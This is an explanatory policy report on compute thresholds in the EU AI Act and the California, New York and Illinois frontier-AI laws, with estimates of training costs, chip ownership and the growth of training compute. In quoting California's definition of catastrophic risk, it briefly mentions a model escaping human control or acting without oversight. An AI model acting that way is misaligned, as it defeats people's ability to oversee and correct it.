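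The lower level begins at about 10^23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. Above that amount, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Narrow tools, such as a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP, are exceptions. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

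The higher level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models at this level must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties at the lower level but not at the higher one.

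A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep counting for as long as they develop the model. The Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so a provider can cross the threshold months after release through further reinforcement learning.

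When a provider notifies the Commission, it may contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. It does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since it regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

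This procedure matters more as models improve. The Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so the standard rises with the best models while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. A provider can therefore argue more easily now than it could have in 2024 that a model just above the threshold lacks such capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the data set. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models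 with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Lawmakers intended the 10^25 threshold as a starting point. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding benchmarks. The Commission can make these changes through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

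The EU's compute threshold had not changed by the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page showing the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment. The EU did amend the AI Act in July, but the changes, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned certain abusive uses and simplified paperwork for smaller companies.

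Enforcement did change in 2026. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to companies based anywhere in the world, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. Officials say in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that they prefer to start with technical discussions with developers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

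### What counts towards the EU total

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training and fine-tuning. If a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute that produced those parameters counts too, so renaming an old model does not reset the total. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

The provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, if that data is not public. This includes the compute spent on samples it threw away. By the same reasoning, the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning should count, although the guidelines do not mention them specifically.

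The Commission excludes several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a model, including red-teaming
- exploratory research and failed experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them
- training the "teacher" model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

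A hypothetical example shows how much these rules matter. A developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion and trains a dense 70-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 20 times as much, because the discarded tokens count too. The total is about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B does not count. If the synthetic text were publicly accessible, the total would apparently fall to 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

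### When modifying a model creates duties

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. In the EU, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The threshold is relative because modifying a larger model takes more compute for the same amount of data.

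If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for modifying a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for modifying any other general-purpose model.

A company that crosses this threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the company has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

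### California's SB 53

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the SB 1047 veto. It has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires companies to disclose information. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute does not mention synthetic data and has no equivalent of the EU's list of what to include and exclude.

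A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, if it has used or intends to use that much compute. Before releasing the model, it must publish a short report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar information. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers.

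The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

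Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

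Only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company that has never begun a training run above the compute threshold has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

The definitions also seem to leave a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much compute. On a literal reading, this is a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on it. In the EU, the first company would already have systemic-risk duties, but the second would not, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

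California lawmakers expected the definitions in SB 53 to become outdated. They wrote in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For now, the state encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. The recommendations go to the state legislature, which would have to pass a new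 law to change the compute threshold, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation.

### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, so a distilled model could be covered even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

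New York's RAISE Act now applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The compute numbers in earlier versions of the New York and Illinois bills may have changed through amendment, so the final statutes are a safer source for the exact definitions.

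| Instrument | Threshold | What counts | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models; 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Training operations; peak speed for clusters | Report security measures and test results; report clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Training operations and their cost | Safety plans | Vetoed September 2024 |
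| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Training operations for closed models | Export licences for model parameters | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, from the guidelines | Compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | All training stages and non-public synthetic data | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
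| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Release and incident reports; published safety frameworks for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP in the June 2025 version; $500 million revenue in the final law | See final statute | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
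| Illinois SB 315 | See final statute | See final statute | Safety frameworks, incident reports, annual audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### One model under EU and California law

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a new model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B used. It intends to offer the model in both Europe and California, and it has never trained a larger one.

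The planned total is four times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of making its estimate, before training has finished. It could argue that the model will be well behind the most advanced ones, perhaps noting that Grok 4 used about 12 times as much compute. It would need benchmark forecasts to support this, because a smaller training run can still produce a highly capable model. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the company has to evaluate the model, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

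The same model is at 40% of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the company does not have to publish a release report or a safety framework, or report incidents to the state, even though its revenue is four times the cutoff for a large developer. The law would cover the model if the company trained it further with more than 6 × 10^25 operations, one and a half times the original amount.

If the company had also trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a large frontier developer and would need a safety framework for the larger model. The smaller one would still need no release report. However, SB 53's whistleblower protections would cover employees who raise concerns about either model, because that part of the law refers to all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

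If a second company later adapted the 4 × 10^25 FLOP model, it would become a provider in the EU after using more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it could not find out or estimate the original model's training compute. In California, it would have no duties unless it used enough compute to become a frontier developer itself.

### The developer does the counting

EU providers can estimate compute either from their chips and running time or from the model's size and data. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, provided the estimate reflects the provider's best judgement and the provider documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 4.0 × 10^25 is therefore within the margin if the true figure is between 2.8 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25.

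This margin doesn't affect the imagined model, which is above 10^25 FLOP either way, but it matters for a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sends no notification, since the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission can demand the records behind such an estimate, but it first needs a reason to request them.

California's SB 53 gives outsiders less information to check. Companies do not have to state training compute in their release reports, and those below the threshold do not have to explain why they are below it. If a company publishes no report for a new model, the public often cannot tell whether the model is exempt or the company miscounted its compute. SB 53 also provides no civil penalty if a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue miscounts and fails to report.

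## Who can afford a training run above the thresholds?

Developers can rent the chips they train on, so rental prices offer the simplest test of the belief that only a few companies can afford a very large training run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 69 million H100-hours, or 100,000 H100s working for about 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many H100-hours.

### The price of the computation

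On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, 10^26 FLOP of computation costs about $205 million, and 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million.

Other measures of the rental price give different totals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices vary much more across individual providers. For customers who make no long-term commitment, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists prices from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies.

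| H100 rental price, 2026 | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest small providers, July | $1.38 | $10 million | $96 million |
| Completed rentals, October | $2.74 | $19 million | $190 million |
| Implied market price, November | $2.95 | $20 million | $205 million |
| Median advertised price, October | $3.53 | $25 million | $245 million |
| Most expensive large cloud, July | $12.29 | $85 million | $853 million |

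A customer who wants tens of millions of chip-hours is unlikely to pay the highest price, and the cheapest providers may not have enough chips, so the three middle rows are the most realistic. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the cost.

At current prices, the run would cost about 30% more on Nvidia's newer B200 chips than on H100s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but it rented for $9.52 an hour in late November.

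In March 2024 Clark estimated that the two runs would cost about $104 million and $10 million, assuming 8-bit training at $2 per chip-hour and including his 50% allowance for failures. At the November 2026 rental price for H100s, the same calculation gives about $154 million and $15 million, or about 50% more. Chip-hour prices rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Over longer periods, however, the price of computation has fallen.

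Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI estimates from the model's benchmark scores that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that would have cost about $50 million, which fits Amodei's description.

### What the rental price leaves out

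The $205 million pays for one successful run. Clark's allowance for failures would raise it to about $307 million. The developer also needs staff, data and many smaller experiments to find out how to train the model.

The final training run is a small part of a leading developer's budget. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. These sums also cover research and serving customers. Anthropic would spend $205 million in about two days at its third-quarter rate.

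Buying the hardware costs far more than renting it for a month. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 each. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion. The owner can use it for years and for many models, so any one run accounts for only a small fraction of the $5 billion. But somebody has to invest the full amount before anyone can rent the chips, and few companies can do that.

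### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

Chip ownership has to be estimated, since companies seldom say how many chips they have. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits that half between the companies using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and Epoch AI attributes all of these to the company that designed them, which is why the five companies' share of all capacity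 is well above their share of Nvidia's sales.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists some gaps in its data. A significant minority of chips falls under "Other", a category nobody has fully broken down. The figures for China omit smuggled chips. Some data centres have several owners, and Epoch AI informally assigns each to the company that appears to control it.

The figures also stop at the end of 2025, and the market has changed quickly since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Broadcom also planned to start selling these chips to outside customers such as Anthropic, which would shift some capacity away from the hyperscalers. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its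 growth in the quarter ending January 2026. The hyperscalers' 71% share may therefore have stopped rising.

### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips but use many of them for other work. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay for its Gemini models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and ads people see on Instagram and Facebook.

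Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably had. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar number. Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000.

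The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are less certain because both share chips with the rest of their parent companies. Epoch AI guesses that each uses roughly half of its parent's capacity, which together comes to about 15% of the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for another 20–30%, so the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's capacity. These shares are also uncertain because they depend on how many chips were running. At the end of 2025 the total was about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install after a sale, or about 12 million if they take six, which would make the developers' shares higher.

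In autumn 2026 Epoch AI began publishing these estimates as a regular dataset, described in *AI Chip Users* (2026). The dataset covers the same five American developers and gives a 90% range for each. The leading developers' share has probably grown since the end of 2025. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its capacity in each of the two previous years, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while world capacity tripled in 2025.

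The company that owns a data centre can be different from the one that uses it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator who knew only who owned the building would ask xAI about a training run there, even though the developer was its competitor Anthropic.

### Who has trained models above each threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve companies trained them. Seven of the companies are American, and they trained 26 of the models. The list ends in mid-2025.

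| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
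| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP on the list, and the figure for Claude is speculative. Grok 4, which xAI released later, also has an estimate above 10^26. Several OpenAI and Google models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so some of these could be above 10^26 as well.

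The count at the lower threshold is uncertain too. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believes, but cannot confirm, are below 10^25 FLOP. Where a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When the researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. No listed model from Huawei, Aramco or Inflection has an estimate more than about 10% above that threshold, so a small error could remove any of these companies from the table.

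Training runs of this size are more concentrated in the United States than smaller ones. American companies developed 79% of the models above 10^25 FLOP, and Chinese companies developed 12%. Among known models above about 10^23 FLOP, the American share is somewhat over half and the Chinese share is a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

No comparable public list covers 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that threshold, so even a leading developer's new releases do not automatically add to the count.

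### China's capacity

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached nearly the same total, starting from the amount of computation Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. OpenAI alone used about 60% as much at the end of 2025.

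Roughly 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China. Chinese companies made about half of them, with Huawei by far the largest supplier. The rest are foreign chips, about half of them bought legally and half smuggled. Chinese companies rent another million or so in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. The rental figure is the least certain part of the estimate, because cloud companies do not disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

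Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the size of China's own data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, about twice the figure for May. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify which buildings were operating, partly by checking whether the fans on their cooling towers were turning. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

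Despite that large gap, Horinger is big enough for a training run above the legal thresholds. If all 81,000 of its H100-equivalents worked on one run at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in under four days and 10^26 in about 36 days. Colossus 2 would need two or three days for the larger run. A developer using Horinger would therefore find it harder to keep up with American developers than to reach either threshold.

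Whether Huawei's chips could sustain such a run is less clear. In an analysis of China's chip industry, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Reuters reported that the model had been trained partly on Huawei chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips. Their use in pre-training would be much stronger evidence that they can sustain a large run than their use in a short round of fine-tuning.

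Chinese chips also cost more for the same capacity. Horinger's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion comes to about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. The supply of Chinese chips is also limited. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

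US and Chinese policies have both made renting computing power abroad more attractive. The US government licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China on condition that buyers use the chips inside the country, while the Chinese government told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had not shipped any H200s under these licences.

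The distance between Chinese developers and their rented chips hardly matters for large training runs, because the heaviest traffic stays inside the data centre. ChinaTalk's doubts about such runs, which are based on delays in sending data over long distances, are therefore not very convincing. The more important limit is that the rented chips are spread over many sites. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad could also be an obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers suggested.

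The United States has begun to restrict this access. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Later that month, EconoTimes reported that the limits could delay Z.AI's next model into 2027 and lengthen the time between releases at Moonshot, another Chinese developer, from six months to a year or more. If so, Chinese developers depend on advanced foreign chips to develop new models as well as to serve customers.

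### Could an outsider rent enough chips?

A well-funded start-up can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and at least two have. Inflection reported training its second model with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and Mistral passed the threshold in 2024. Such a run costs $20–30 million, including an allowance for failed attempts, and many technology companies can afford that. For this reason, Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

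The higher threshold is a more serious barrier for start-ups. Most cannot spend $200–300 million on a single model, but one backed by large investors could. It would not need 100,000 chips at once. Amazon advertises clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or similar chips, according to IntuitionLabs. A cluster of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in just under five months.

Finding a provider with that many chips available may be harder than raising the money. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, compares trying to rent a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". Large cloud companies have little reason to set aside 20,000 chips for a newcomer for five months while Anthropic and OpenAI are signing multi-year contracts. The shortage favours established customers, but it could end if demand falls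 or supply catches up.

No university appears on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. A national research programme might pay $20 million for one run, but a university department would struggle to justify it, and almost no university could afford $205 million. In practice, academic research therefore stays below both thresholds without a written exemption.

For a government, even the larger sum is small compared with the cost of ordinary defence or infrastructure projects. The government would still need engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one model, and it would have to find another source of chips if foreign suppliers refused to sell or rent them. Saudi Arabia is a partial example, because its mostly state-owned oil company, Aramco, has a model trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

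### Whom a regulator would have to watch

Concentrated chip ownership helps regulators, because records from five companies could cover most of the world's AI capacity, and many other developers are their customers. But all five are American, so the US government can demand those records much more easily than European or Asian governments can. The EU has to rely mainly on developers wanting to sell their models in Europe.

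Monitoring only the leading developers would miss much of the available capacity. If they used less than half of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, more than 8 million were used by others or for other work. That is equivalent to 80 clusters of 100,000 H100s, each able to perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. Much of this capacity runs recommendation systems, openly available models and other services, and much of it is in clusters too small for such a run. Owners would lose income by switching it to training, but nothing technical prevents the larger owners from doing so.

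The leading group of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI trained 23 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. The other ten came from seven companies, including a chip designer, a telecommunications manufacturer and an oil producer.

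## Is the growth of training compute slowing?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, and reliable figures for individual training runs become scarce at about the same time. Until then, according to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months.

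Companies are adding more computing capacity in 2026 than ever, but as of September the largest training run with a public estimate was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

### Measuring the trend

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Training compute of frontier AI models* calculates the growth rate from every model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It plots each model's compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. Using ten models keeps one unusual run from determining the result, but it also means the line can keep rising for a while after the record for training compute has stalled, as other developers catch up.

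The training compute of these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024. A slowdown around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year, fits the data best. One possible reason is that early experiments used little of the computing power available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are in the sample. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, lowers the recent figure to 3.3.

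Training compute for the largest language models grew faster than this at first because it started low. Around 2020 it caught up with the compute used for the largest AI systems of other kinds, and since then it has grown about fivefold a year.

The researchers also checked whether a constant growth rate would have predicted the compute used to train later models. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4 times a year gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. The estimates for those models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, estimated growth averaged 4.2 times a year, so the record's growth was still within the usual range in July 2025.

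### How errors affect the trend

Only when the details are public can Epoch AI estimate training compute by counting operations or from the hardware used. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The last resort is to infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute they know. They use the curve to estimate how much compute would have produced the new model's score, then take the median estimate across all benchmarks. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range that extends to a factor of 5. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, since better training methods raise scores without extra compute.

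Errors of this size hardly affect the long-term trend. At 5 times a year, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, so a threefold error in the latest figure would change the estimated annual growth only to about 4 or 6 times. Over 18 months, the same error could make fivefold annual growth look like 2.4 or 10 times a year. A recent slowdown is therefore much harder to detect than the growth of the past six years.

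Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models. Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to them, because they also gain performance from computation at inference. Most leading models since early 2025 have been reasoning models, so this fallback method can't be used for most of the models that would show whether growth is slowing. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the rate of 5 times a year mainly describes earlier years.

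### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor since 2018 for the largest models.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
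| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of about 3.6 times a year, slightly less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI found for training compute directly over the same period. The researchers attribute the difference to gaps in the data, since they know the chip count for some models and the training time for others. Developers also used each chip more fully, with utilisation rising by about 10% a year, but that figure is based on only 22 models.

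OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 A100 chips. xAI trained Grok-3, the predecessor of Grok 4, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times as much, on a little over 100,000 H100s. The increase came from using about four times as many chips, each about 3.2 times as fast, and, assuming equal utilisation, running them for about 1.7 times as long.

Chip makers can keep improving their chips, and developers can keep buying more of them, as long as money and supply allow. But developers benefit from lengthening a training run only up to a point, beyond which a longer run produces a worse model than a shorter one that starts later.

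### Why longer runs stop paying

A developer that starts a long training run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, while both keep improving. Epoch AI assumes that each year training methods become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. Together, these gains make a dollar of training about 4 times as productive after a year, or about 12% more productive with each month of waiting.

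Suppose the release date is fixed. If the developer planned to train for 18 months, starting a month late costs it about 6% of its training time but makes the rest 12% more productive, so waiting is better. If it planned to train for four months, the delay costs 25% of the time and is not worth it. The gain and the loss balance at this length:

**best run length = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months**

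Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the best length of a training run. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows precisely how fast methods improve. If they improved by a factor of 2 a year, the best length would be about a year, and if they improved by a factor of 6, it would be less than six months.

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If that continues, runs will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of past growth in training compute. If runs stopped getting longer, that growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3 times.

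Under the same assumptions, a one-year run yields 94% as much effective compute as the best possible run, so a developer with a good reason to train for that long would lose little. An 18-month run yields 70%. The legal thresholds are set in raw operations, which keep rising with the length of the run even as effective compute falls.

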